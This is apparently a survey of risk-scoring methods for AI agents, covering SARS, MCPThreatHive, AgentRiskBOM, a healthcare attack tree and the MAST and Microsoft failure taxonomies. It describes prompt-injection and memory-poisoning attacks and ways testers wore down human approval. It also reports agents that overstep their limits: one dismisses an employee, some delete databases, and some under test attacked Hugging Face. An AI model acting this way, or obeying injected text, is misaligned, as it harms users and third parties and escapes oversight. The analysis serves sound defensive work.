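Suppose an attack on the invoice agent needs three steps. The model has to extract the attacker's account number, ignore the different number in the supplier register, and submit the payment. When tested separately, these steps succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. A successful attack costs the company $10,000. The last column adds a formatting step that passes on the false number 90% of the time.

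| Rule | Calculation for three steps | Result | With the fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sum | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Product | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Tail measure | Average loss in the worst 5% of runs | $2,000 | $1,800 |

Unlike the other rules, the tail measure requires the size of the loss and how often the steps fail together, which can't be worked out from the three success rates. The $2,000 figure is for steps that fail independently. The attack then succeeds in 1% of runs, which is a fifth of the worst 5%, so the average loss across that 5% is a fifth of $10,000. If the same hidden text tends to defeat every step, the attack could succeed in as many as 10% of runs. All of the worst 5% would then lose the full $10,000, although the three scores, and therefore their maximum, sum and product, would be unchanged.

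The maximum suits alternative routes to the same harm, since an attacker will probably take the easiest. It is a poor summary of steps that must all succeed, because it would rate this attack at 0.5 when it can't be more likely than 0.1. The sum has no useful meaning for such steps, and with the fourth step it exceeds 1. The product is the best of the four for the likelihood of a single path, provided the assessor measures each step in runs where the earlier steps succeeded. The tail measure is more informative than any of the four for estimating how much money the company could lose on a bad day.

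The company can avoid much of this arithmetic by counting how many of its test invoices lead to a payment at the simulated bank. That count would reflect any tendency of the steps to fail together. But rare failures take many runs to find. Even if 300 independent runs produced no fraudulent payment, the true rate for those attacks could still be about 1%.

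## Scores for tools and skills

A company can test a finished workflow by counting how many attacks succeed, but it has to decide earlier which tools the agent may use. Some of those tools come in skills, the packages of instructions and code that an agent loads to learn a task. A malicious author can use a skill's instructions to make the agent misuse a tool it already has, without including any harmful code.

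A tool's risk depends first on its permissions. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) examined 261,891 lines of logs from an agent using four skills. Most of the confirmed attacks involved tools that run commands, write files, install skills or start other agents, while read-only tools produced almost none.

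A tool's risk depends on the data it handles as well as its permissions, but Narayanan and Nagaraj give any tool that only reads internal data the lowest of their four weights, whether it reads a lunch menu or a list of passwords. The risk also depends on the agent's other tools, because steps that are safe individually can be unsafe together. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool that returns a malicious payload, which a file-writing tool then saves to disk.

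### The Skill Agentic Risk Score

Hossain and colleagues propose the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS), in which a language model reads the whole skill and rates it from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | Rating of 0 | Rating of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk: how easily text can redirect the skill | 2 | No free text affects the tools | User text enters the instructions unfiltered |
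| Data gravity: sensitivity of the data within reach | 1.5 | Public data | Health records, private keys or payment details |
| Action irreversibility | 1.5 | Only reads | Deletes, pays, publishes or sends messages |
| Blast radius: who a successful attack would affect | 2 | Only the user | Third parties or outside systems |
| Chain amplification: extra danger in combination with other skills | 2 | None | Combinations allow theft, spread or lasting access |

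The score is the weighted sum of the ratings divided by 2.7. The largest possible sum is 27, so the score is between 0 and 10. Scores up to 3.9 are labeled Benign, 4.0 to 6.9 Suspicious, and 7.0 or more Malicious. The Malicious label is provisional until the skill does something harmful in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

*SkillVetBench*, a companion paper, works through an invented inbox cleaner that searches a user's mailbox and deletes the messages the user describes. In the order of the table, its ratings are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2:

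- (6 + 3 + 4.5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 2.7 = 7.2

Hossain and colleagues give instruction fidelity, blast radius and chain amplification a weight of 2 because they consider hijacking, spread and chaining the main sources of risk in agent systems. They give the other two dimensions 1.5 because sensitive data and irreversible actions make an attack worse but don't give the attacker a way in. That distinction is reasonable, but by the same argument blast radius should also get 1.5, because it measures how far the harm spreads and doesn't give the attacker a way in either.

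The companion paper gives another reason for the weights. It says three dimensions have a weight of 2 because scanners that inspect code are least able to detect them. The other two have a lower weight because they often rise and fall with the impact ratings in CVSS, so a higher weight would count the same harm twice. But the researchers report SARS and CVSS separately, so a higher weight would not count the harm twice in either score. They acknowledge that the weights are "a design choice, not a fitted parameter".

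They also recalculated two scores with equal weights. The average for skills that poison an agent's memory changed from 6.65 to 6.59, and the score for a skill that controls a Windows desktop stayed at 8.0. In both cases, the dimensions with different weights have similar average ratings, so changing the weights could hardly affect the score. Recalculating the score of a skill with very uneven ratings would be a harder test.

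### A destructive skill that scores as benign

Suppose a skill's only command permanently deletes its user's medical records. The skill accepts no free text, affects nobody else and becomes no more dangerous alongside other skills, so it scores 0 on three dimensions. It scores 3 on both data gravity and irreversibility.

- (1.5 × 3 + 1.5 × 3) ÷ 2.7 = 3.3, or Benign

With equal weights the score would be 4.0, or Suspicious.

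The Benign label is defensible as a judgment about malice if the author openly describes the skill as a deletion tool, since the power to do harm isn't evidence of bad intent. But the same skill would still score 3.3 if the author advertised it as a backup tool, because none of the five dimensions covers whether a skill matches its description. *SkillVetBench* checks this in a separate review, which doesn't affect the score.

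A score of 3.3 is much too low as a measure of potential harm. Even without an attacker, one mistaken call would destroy data that the user may be unable to replace. The two maximum ratings reflect this danger accurately, but the three zeros lower the total. A company worried about harm could send any skill with a 3 on both of those dimensions to a human reviewer, whatever its total.

The inbox cleaner has the opposite problem, because it does what its user asks but scores 7.2, which is in the Malicious range. The companion paper changes the labels to Low, Medium, High and Critical. These suit the dimensions better because the dimensions mostly measure what could go wrong. The new labels also make the deletion skill's score harder to defend, because "Low" describes harm rather than the author.

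Human reviewers have trouble with this distinction too. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers examined 359 skills that detectors had flagged in public marketplaces. They judged 131 malicious and 27 harmless. Another 80 were offensive security tools, which are dangerous by design but don't attack their user. The reviewers couldn't decide on the remaining 121.

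*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that the three scanners used by the ClawHub marketplace rarely agree either. The same capability can be acceptable or not depending on who wrote the skill, what the author disclosed and how much authority the agent has. The paper recommends keeping potential risk separate from the final verdict. *LatentTriad* (2026) uses a judge that tests more narrowly for malice. The judge is prompted to look for malicious behaviour, deceptive intent and policy violations, and can answer only "Malicious" or "Benign". It might correctly clear an honestly described deletion tool, but a company still wouldn't know how much damage the tool could do.

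### What the skill benchmark tested

Hossain and colleagues tested their method on 100 skills from ClawHub, 78 of them malicious and 22 benign. The method's language model flagged all 78 malicious skills as at least suspicious and none of the benign ones. It outperformed ordinary scanners most on prompt injection, where the harmful part is plain text. The model flagged all 19 such skills, ClawHub's own scanner flagged three, and VirusTotal, a widely used malware scanner, flagged none. This is good evidence that scanners need to check a skill's instructions as well as its code.

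The benchmark is weaker evidence that the method can recognise malice. The researchers chose benign skills that showed none of the seven kinds of weakness they looked for. These skills averaged only 0.32 for data gravity and 0.14 for irreversibility, so very few could have deleted anything or reached sensitive data. The benchmark therefore barely tests the difficult case, a benign skill with dangerous capabilities.

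The malicious labels are also uncertain. The researchers describe these skills as confirmed malicious, but the original labels came from the marketplace's review system. The researchers selected only ten skills for the sandbox, and six received a Malicious verdict. Some of the sandbox findings describe carelessness, such as a skill keeping research credentials in an unencrypted file.

The scores depend heavily on which model is the judge. For the same skills, the average SARS ranged from 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B, which is rated Benign, to 5.57 with a small Llama model, which is rated Suspicious. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining several judges. All four judges are open models from 2023 and 2024, so scores from newer models may differ less.

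One of the four judges, Qwen2.5-32B, reportedly flagged 95% of the skills. That would include at least 17 of the 22 benign ones, which conflicts with the claim of no false alarms unless that claim is based on another judge's results. A leaderboard table in *SkillVetBench* lists the same average scores for Qwen2.5-32B but shows that it flagged 79.2% of 120 evaluations, or 95 evaluations. The "95%" may therefore be a count mistaken for a percentage.

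### MCPThreatHive and the DREAD method

MCPThreatHive is an open-source platform that collects reports of attacks on tools connected through MCP. A language model sorts the reports into 38 types of threat, and a formula ranks them, so the scores apply to ways of attacking tools rather than to individual tools. Shen and colleagues adapted the formula from DREAD, an older Microsoft method that rates a threat's damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability.

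Their version has four factors. The last two columns show their example, in which an attacker types hostile instructions directly to the agent.

| Factor | Default weight | Scale | Rating | Weighted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of impact | 0.35 | Level out of 7 | 6/7 | 0.300 |
| Attack success rate | 0.30 | 0 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| Persistence and scope | 0.20 | 0.5 brief, 0.75 one session, 1 long-term | 0.75 | 0.150 |
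| Ease of exploitation | 0.15 | 0.33 insiders only, 0.66 moderate, 1 trivial | 1 | 0.150 |

The weighted ratings add up to 0.855. A multiplier then raises the scores of threats that Shen and colleagues consider specific to agents. The multiplier is 1.20 for attacks that work through the model's interpretation of text, 1.15 for attacks that chain tools together, and 1.10 for attacks that are hard to observe as they happen. The platform multiplies the result by 10 and caps it at 10.

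- 0.855 × 1.20 × 10 = 10.26, which the cap reduces to 10.0 (Critical)

The formula includes the attack success rate, which AIVSS lacks, so a company could enter results from its own tests. But it adds the success rate to the other factors instead of multiplying by it. If the attack in the example never succeeded, the other three factors would still give it a score of 0.600 × 1.20 × 10 = 7.2, or High. The score is capped at 10.0, which the attack reaches at a success rate of about 78%, so a defence that reduced the rate from 95% to 80% wouldn't change the score.

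The multipliers can also outweigh the factors. Indirect prompt injection that chains several tools and leaves little trace could qualify for all three multipliers. Shen and colleagues don't explain how to combine them, but multiplying them together gives 1.518. Any threat scoring 6.6 or more before the multipliers would then reach 10, even though 6.6 is only Medium.

The numbers have very little support. Shen and colleagues describe the weights as an example that organisations can change, and they don't derive them or the multipliers. They point out that the score of 10.0 agrees with evidence that direct prompt injection is the most exploitable threat to MCP systems. But the ratings for success rate and ease already reflect that judgement, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

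Shen and colleagues tested the platform on only one attack, a known case from 2025 in which hidden instructions in a public GitHub repository led an agent to steal access tokens from a private one. The platform read a news article about the attack and assigned the same categories as human experts. This was an easy test because the search query that found the article already contained the words "prompt injection". The published results also don't include a risk score for the attack, so they provide no evidence about the formula. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they need more incidents to measure how accurately the platform classifies threats.

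### AgentRiskBOM: an inventory of what an agent may do

Both scores leave out the agent's other tools. The judge for SARS has to guess which other skills a user might install, and MCPThreatHive applies the same 1.15 to every chain. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) starts from the whole agent and extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components that helps a company find which of its products contain a vulnerable library. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar inventory for agents, but only as a concept.

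An AgentRiskBOM file records an agent's tools and their permissions, its credentials, its memory and data sources, and its links to other agents. It also records which actions need approval and what the agent logs. For the invoice agent, a reviewer could see in one place that it reads attachments from strangers and can send money without approval.

A scoring program turns the file into a score out of 100. The score is based on autonomy, the risk tier of the most powerful tool, data sensitivity, external exposure, memory persistence and weak governance, such as missing logs. Dutta and Moharir applied the program to 13 open-source agents. Seven were in their "high-risk quadrant", which means they had an autonomy level of at least A3 and a tool in tier T4 or above. However, only AutoGPT, which scored 71.0, reached the High score band. The average score was 53.5, and no agent was in the Critical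 or Low band.

The two results differ because the quadrant uses only two of the six inputs. An agent that can run destructive commands by itself is in the quadrant whatever data it handles, but less sensitive data or a shorter memory can lower its total score. The deletion skill's SARS was low for the same reason. Dutta and Moharir don't give the weights in the paper, so readers can't work out which inputs kept the other six agents out of the High band.

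The band boundaries may also explain part of the difference. Dutta and Moharir scored the agents with a second formula, which used penalties and different weights. The two formulas ranked the agents in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.73, but assigned the same band to only six of the 13 agents (46%). Dutta and Moharir conclude that human reviewers need to calibrate the bands. Until then, the single High score is poor evidence that the other 12 agents are safe. The quadrant is a better guide to which agents a person should review, which is its intended use, but it selects more than half of the agents.

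### Whether the inventory makes every risk visible

Dutta and Moharir report that their inventory makes 100% of the applicable risk categories visible, compared with 10.5% for an SBOM and 20.9% for an AI-BOM (an inventory that covers models and their training). A category counts as visible if the inventory has the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. For example, the fields for "missing approval" include approval rules and the agent's autonomy level.

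The researchers chose the 14 categories, decided which fields each one needs, and designed the inventory that contains those fields, so a result of 100% was almost certain. Most of the 14 categories concern what an agent may do, but an SBOM is meant to list software components, so it has no field for approval rules.

The result of another of their comparisons depends heavily on the choice of items to score. They list 16 items an inventory could describe and give each inventory 1 point for full coverage and 0.5 for partial coverage. AgentRiskBOM gets 14 points, and the three older types get between 1 and 2. But the older types all score 0 on 13 of the items. On the other three (software dependencies, model details and the origin of datasets), the ranking is different.

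| Inventory | All 16 items | The three items that older inventories cover |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI-BOM | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ML-BOM (machine-learning models) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| AgentRiskBOM | 14.0 | 1.0 |

A ranking based only on those three items would put AgentRiskBOM joint last. That would be just as unfair, since Dutta and Moharir designed it to refer to the older inventories, not replace them. The comparison shows that an SBOM or AI-BOM alone leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know about an agent's powers, but not that AgentRiskBOM covers every important risk or that a reviewer who reads it will notice the ones it covers.

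The inventory may be more useful for tracking changes than for scoring. Dutta and Moharir made 33 changes to the files, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their program detected all of them. This is unsurprising, because the program compares the same fields that they changed. Still, a company could use it to stop a developer from giving the invoice agent a new payment tool without a review. The program might not catch an attacker who turned off approval on a running agent, as in the one-click attack on OpenClaw, because the file contains only what the company has declared. To catch that, the company would also need to compare the file regularly with the agent's actual settings.

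## Domain harms and failures without an attacker

An inventory such as AgentRiskBOM can show that an agent is able to change a prescription, but not how badly a wrong dose would hurt the patient. OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS don't show this either, because they describe attacks that could hit almost any organisation. They also deal mainly with attackers, although an agent can choose a wrong dose without being attacked. Some researchers have written a scale of harm for one kind of workflow, and others have catalogued the ways agents fail on their own.

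### From a medical goal to a score

Nagaraja and Bahsi began their assessment of a healthcare assistant with three goals an attacker might have: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, or cutting off access to the system. They drew an attack tree for each but published scores only for the first.

The attacker's goal is at the root of the tree, and five branches lead to it: prompt injection, poorly managed user sessions, errors in the orchestrating agent, tampering with the model, and interception of web traffic. Each branch divides into the conditions the attacker needs. Any one condition is enough at an OR node, so the attacker could reach the channel that carries prompts by either compromising a user's device or finding a leaked access key. An AND node requires every condition. For example, an attacker can poison the model only if they have access to the training data,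 the hospital still retrains the model, and the data is weakly filtered.

The assessor rates each risk on two scales.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs insider access or rare conditions | No clinical harm |
| 2 | Needs effort, stealth or some misconfiguration | A few non-critical patients, easily put right |
| 3 | Feasible with moderate effort | Recoverable harm to one patient |
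| 4 | Known techniques exist, against moderate defences | Serious harm to one patient, or moderate harm to many |
| 5 | Trivial, or already seen in practice | Life-threatening harm or system-wide failure |

All five branches of the first tree can contribute to the risk that the assistant misdiagnoses a critical illness such as a stroke. Nagaraja and Bahsi judge direct prompt injection the most plausible, because the attacker needs only ordinary access and no medical knowledge, and they rate it 4. They rate errors in the orchestrating agent and tampering with the model 2 or 3. The whole risk takes the rating of its most plausible path. A missed stroke can kill, so the impact is 5 and the score is 4 × 5 = 20.

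| Risk | Main path | Likelihood | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | Prompt injection | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong medication advice | Prompt injection, such as an order to ignore an allergy | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedure | Prompt injection combined with manipulation of the orchestrating agent | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affects another's care | Poor separation of sessions | 3 | 3 | 9 |

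This rule suits branches that are alternatives, but the unauthorised procedure usually requires two things to go wrong. Its likelihood of 3 fits the less likely of the two.

The likelihood of 4 for prompt injection could be too low or too high. Nagaraja and Bahsi describe the attack as easy and visible in real deployments, which would earn a 5 on their own scale and raise the misdiagnosis score to 25. But an outsider who types a hostile prompt into his own session mostly misleads himself. To harm somebody else, he has to take over that person's session or hide the instruction in material that the assistant reads for other patients. The tree includes these conditions, but the rating seems to cover only writing the prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to have healthcare and security experts check the results.

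### What a general scale misses, and what a local one costs

CVSS would record the wrong diagnosis and the wrong dose mainly as losses of integrity, and a wrong appointment time could get the same rating. CVSS 4.0 lets an organisation record that a flaw could seriously injure someone, but the value is the same for one injury as for many deaths. The clinical scale separates harm that a doctor can reverse from fatal harm, and harm to one patient from harm to many.

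The clinical scale, however, doesn't account for privacy harm. Its lowest level is for events without clinical harm, so a leak of every health record in the hospital might score 1 if nobody's treatment changed. Yet leaking records is one of the three goals the study assesses. To score it sensibly, Nagaraja and Bahsi would need different wording for privacy and a way to compare a 4 for privacy with a 4 for injury.

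Local scales also make it harder to compare organisations. Suppose a small company rates a $40,000 loss as 4 and a large one rates it as 2. Both may be right about their own finances. If the likelihood is 4, a vendor that sells both companies the same invoice agent would get scores of 16 and 8 for the same flaw and the same loss. The small company's 16 also doesn't mean that its fraud is as bad as the hospital's wrong medication.

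A company can regain some of this by writing the consequence next to the number, such as "$40,000, unlikely to be recovered". It is harder to replace the testing that a shared scale may get. The AP2 researchers had eight people repeat their ratings, but few accounts departments will do the same for a scale they wrote themselves.

The fourth risk in the healthcare study also shows the second gap. An assistant that fails to clear its memory could mix up two patients without any attacker involved. The study's likelihood scale covers only attacks, so it doesn't measure how often the mix-up happens by accident.

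### Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy that includes attacks and accidents. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team drew on tests of the company's own agents, reviews by other Microsoft groups and interviews with outside practitioners.

*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a whitepaper by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists the ways AI agents fail and classifies each failure as security or safety, and as novel or existing. A security failure is a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, while a safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and typically harms users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents. Existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

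| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 4, such as an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety | 6, such as a malicious agent that joins the system |
| Existing | 7, such as hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions | 10, such as memory poisoning and excessive agency |

The safety column contains most of the accidents. In one example, a user discussing a database record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. In another, an agent that has to keep adding entries to a nearly full database deletes the existing ones to make room.

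However, the division between safety and security doesn't separate accidents from attacks. Both agents destroy data, which is a loss of integrity and availability, yet both examples are under safety. Excessive agency is under security, but its example has no attacker. In that example, a manager asks an HR agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent dismisses the employee. An assessor who wants only accidents therefore has to search both columns.

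Bryan and colleagues' case study shows why it can be a mistake to treat the two separately. They built an email assistant on GPT-4o that decides for itself what to store in its memory. The attacker sent it one email telling it to forward messages about internal code to an outside address, and the assistant stored the instruction. The researchers then sent 30 test emails, ten of which asked about code and needed a reply. The attack worked on four of the ten. It failed on the other six because the assistant replied without consulting its memory.

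When the researchers next changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to search its memory before every reply, the attack's success rate rose to more than 80%. A developer who cared only about reliability would have welcomed the new instructions, since an assistant that doesn't check its memory gives worse answers. Ten emails are too few to measure either rate precisely, but the explanation for the increase is convincing. The assistant still handled unrelated emails correctly, so routine quality checks might not have revealed the poisoning.

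The second edition leans further towards attacks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), from June, lists seven new failure modes:

- compromise of an agent's supply chain;
- goal hijacking;
- false claims of identity or permission between agents;
- visual attacks on agents that operate a screen;
- contamination of a long session by something planted early in it;
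- abuse of MCP and plugins;
- disclosure of how the agent works.

All seven are attacks or help an attacker prepare one. This is expected, because the evidence comes from a year of exercises in which testers played attackers. Such exercises are unlikely to catch an agent that misreads an instruction on its own, so the lack of new safety entries doesn't mean that no new accidents happened.

In those exercises, human approval was the safeguard that testers bypassed most consistently. They tired reviewers with repeated requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft recommends writing the approval summary from the tool call rather than the agent's description of it. This would also help with honest mistakes, because a clerk would see the account about to receive the money.

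Microsoft's list and OWASP's agentic list are not independent. Microsoft notes that Pete Bryan and Daniel Jones, who worked on the first edition of its list, also sat on OWASP's review board for the agentic list.

### MAST: failures found in ordinary runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), which covers failures that occur without an attacker. It is based on a study of teams of agents doing ordinary tasks in seven software frameworks.

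Expert annotators read 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, and labelled what went wrong. They used grounded theory, which builds categories from the data instead of starting with a list. After comparing their labels and refining the definitions, they had 14 failure modes in three categories. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, reached a high 0.88 out of 1. But the annotators had shaped the definitions together, and newcomers might agree less.

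Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label 1,642 traces. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which reuses MAST, cites the original check of that model against the experts, which found 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, presumably because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so the kappa is more informative than the accuracy.

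| Category | Share of failures | Most common mode |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating a step, 15.7% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting differently from one's own reasoning, 13.2% |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Incorrect verification, 9.1% |

Not knowing when to stop (12.4%) and disobeying the task specification (11.8%) were also common design failures. The percentages add up to 100%, so they are shares of the failures found, not of the runs. An assessor therefore can't read 9.1% as the chance that a check will go wrong.

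The shares are also rough. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes earlier figures of 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30% for the three categories, from just over 200 traces. Labels for individual failure modes are probably less reliable than those for categories. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses its own taxonomy, reports that models could sometimes recognise broad kinds of error in a debate between agents but struggled with specific ones. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite unrelated to the Cloud Security Alliance's framework of the same name, found that model judges could disagree about the cause of a failure even when given the same answer.

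A frequent failure mode isn't necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs of agents that investigate problems. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition appeared in 71% of the successful runs and 59% of the failed ones. Some repetition may be part of a thorough search. An assessor who gave the most common mode the highest risk score would penalise behaviour that was more common in successful runs.

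### How later work extends and disputes MAST

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) presents the broadest challenge. It sorts failures from the research literature and GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the GitHub failures and 67% of the literature records belong to types with no counterpart in MAST. The researchers also inspected 50 GitHub failures individually and judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, whereas matching by type had put the number at 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50, so the exact share depends on the matching method, but both put most of the failures outside MAST.

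The likely reason is that MAST comes from records of agents at work, while the GitHub failures arose as developers built, connected and maintained their systems. All 14 MAST modes have a match in the larger taxonomy, though MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

MAST also assumes that the agents are on the same side. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that represent different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 recorded runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, an agent files a report saying that nobody provided a document, when another agent has the document but was never asked for it.

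No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. The design partly explains this in some scenarios, where only one agent could browse the web. But Shekkizhar and colleagues report the same pattern across all eight groups of scenarios, and agents that noticed a contradiction often did nothing about it. If a supplier's agent told the invoice agent that the supplier's bank details had changed, the company shouldn't count on the model to seek confirmation.

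The invoice agent works alone, so some MAST modes don't apply to it as written. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts the list for single agents that operate a computer. It drops modes such as disobeying a role, and redefines communication breakdown as the agent losing information between its own steps.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) goes further and generates a new list from each system's traces. It accepts a list only if independent annotators can apply it consistently to traces that weren't used to make it. MAST remained a strong baseline in its experiments. As with a clinical scale, a company that uses a list made for one system can't easily compare its results with anyone else's.

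### One wrong supplier on three lists

Suppose the company's supplier register contains both Northgate Supplies and Northgate Supply. A genuine invoice arrives from the first. The agent's search returns both names, and the model picks the second. To defend against forged invoices, the company lets the agent pay only accounts in the register, so the agent puts the second supplier's account in the draft. The model then checks the draft against the second supplier's register entry, and they match because both contain the same account. Nobody reviews the model's check, and the agent pays the wrong supplier.

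| What happens | MAST | ASI Top 10 | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sees two similar names and doesn't ask which is right | Failure to ask for clarification | No entry | No entry |
| It picks the wrong one | No entry for a plain wrong choice | No entry | No entry |
| It verifies the draft against the wrong register entry | No or incomplete verification | No entry | No entry |
| It pays the wrong company | No entry for the harm | Tool misuse (ASI02), read broadly | No entry |

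MAST describes the mistake best. Its label is incomplete verification, because the model never rechecks the invoice. If the model had rechecked it and missed the difference, the label would be incorrect verification. These labels would be the same if the agent only filed invoices and no money moved, so MAST can't show how much the error matters.

The ASI Top 10 has an entry only for the last step. If a clerk approved the payment, human trust exploitation (ASI09) might apply as well. ATLAS has no entry for any of the steps because it covers only adversaries. AIVSS helps little because it starts from a CVSS score, which assumes an attacker.

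An assessor who examined one node at a time could easily miss the error, because the search correctly returns both suppliers and the verification step compares what it is meant to compare. To find the error, the assessor would have to follow the supplier's name from the invoice to the payment.

### One list or two

The best reason to score security and reliability separately is that a company can estimate the likelihood of accidents from past records much better than the likelihood of attacks. If its agent handles 2,000 invoices a month and pays the wrong supplier for one in 1,000, it makes two wrong payments a month. At $4,000 each, with three quarters of the money recovered, the company loses about $2,000 a month. A fraudster, by contrast, chooses the largest invoice, repeats whatever works and changes method when it stops working.

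The evidence also comes from different people, since engineers find accidents in logs and red teams find attacks by attempting them. Microsoft's second edition suggests how new evidence from one of these groups can affect a list that covers both.

The main argument for joining the lists is that accidents and attacks often involve the same weakness. A fraudster who learned about the Northgate mix-up could get a company with a nearly identical name onto the register and profit regularly from what had been a rare mistake. Comparing the tax number on the invoice with the one on the register would prevent both the mistake and the fraud. If separate teams keep separate lists, each might decide that its half of the problem is too small to fix. Or one team might make the other's problem worse, as the new instructions did in Microsoft's email experiment.

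When something goes wrong, the cause may not be obvious either. *LumiMAS* (2025), which presents a monitoring system for teams of agents, links prompt injection, memory poisoning and plain hallucination to the same MAST mode, in which an agent drifts away from its task. An observer would see the drift before knowing whether an attacker caused it. Some events also don't fit neatly into either list. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face the previous month, with no outside attacker directing them.

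The arguments for joining are mostly about finding weaknesses, and the arguments for separation are mostly about estimating likelihood. A company can satisfy both by listing each weakness once, with separate ratings for accidents and attacks. For the supplier mix-up, the accident rating would be based on the two wrong payments a month. The attack rating would be a guess about something rarer and probably more expensive, and the assessor should label it as a guess.

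## How axes and weights are chosen, and what they change

A company that rates the supplier mix-up once as an accident and once as an attack must still decide how much weight to give each rating when comparing that weakness with others. The scoring systems covered so far differ widely in how they set these weights.

| System | What it scores | Axes | Source of weights | Rule for combining | Evidence of validity |
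|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | A software flaw | Five exploitability and six impact questions | Experts' ranking of 270 sets of answers | Position in the ranking | Experts' comparisons |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A flaw in an agent | CVSS score and ten agent factors | Equal weights; multipliers set by the project | Adds part of the gap to 10 | Ten invented examples |
| AIVSS 0.5, in the AP2 study | 48 threats to a payment protocol | CVSS score and ten agent factors | Equal weights | Average | Eight raters mostly agreed on bands |
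| Healthcare study | Harm to patients | Likelihood and impact | None | Multiplication | None yet; expert review planned |
| AIRA tests | An attack's effect at a node | Success of the attack | Equal weight for every run | Average | 2,310 runs; people checked 99 outputs |
| ATAG | An attack path | Success rate and rule score | Measured rates and the team's rules | Multiplication | Two case studies |
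| Recursive Governance | A bank's agent | Impact, autonomy and tools | Authors' choice | Product plus a capped sum | A simulation of 17 agents |
| TAS | An agent's next action | Cost | Fixed rules and a model's judgement | Average of the worst 5% | Benchmark attacks |
| SARS | A skill | Five dimensions | Authors' choice | Weighted sum | 100 skills with uncertain labels |
| MCPThreatHive | A type of attack on tools | Four factors | Authors' example | Weighted sum, then multipliers | One known attack, without a score |
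| AgentRiskBOM | A whole agent | Six inputs | Unpublished | Score out of 100 | 13 agents; two formulas gave six of them the same band |

In most rows, the system's designers also chose its weights, and none of the evidence compares scores with later losses. If two systems give the invoice agent different scores, the company has to examine how each system's axes and weights were chosen, because it can't compare their track records.

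### What makes a useful axis

Two axes that measure the same thing count it twice. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated tester that uses each result to choose its next attack. The paper scores every finding on severity, blast radius, reproducibility and confidence. If the judge already considers the number of victims when rating severity, blast radius counts them again. A company can look for this overlap by rating a dozen past cases. If two axes nearly always rise and fall together, the second is probably adding weight but little information.

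Confidence has a different problem, because it measures how sure the judge is, not how great the danger is. Including it in the sum lowers the score of a possible catastrophe when the judge is unsure, which is when a person should take a second look. It would be better to report confidence next to the score.

An axis also needs to have ratings that differ between the things being compared. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a method for scoring an agent's actions, bases its core axes on a comparison of 11 AI governance frameworks. Accountability appears in all 11, and transparency and fairness each appear in ten. The comparison shows what regulators and standards bodies care about, but the five nodes of the invoice workflow would get much the same rating for accountability. In a weighted sum, that axis would add about the same amount to every score and do little to rank the nodes. Reversibility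 is more useful here because it differs sharply between drafting a payment and sending one.

Two people who look at the same evidence should also be able to give the same rating. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveys 55 papers on evaluating agents, each coded independently by Caban and three language models. The coders agreed closely on the factual question of which agreement statistic, if any, a paper reported (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834). They agreed less on whether the statistic suited the study's design (alpha of 0.536). Assessors are likewise likely to agree more readily on whether a tool can send money than on how opaque an agent's reasoning is.

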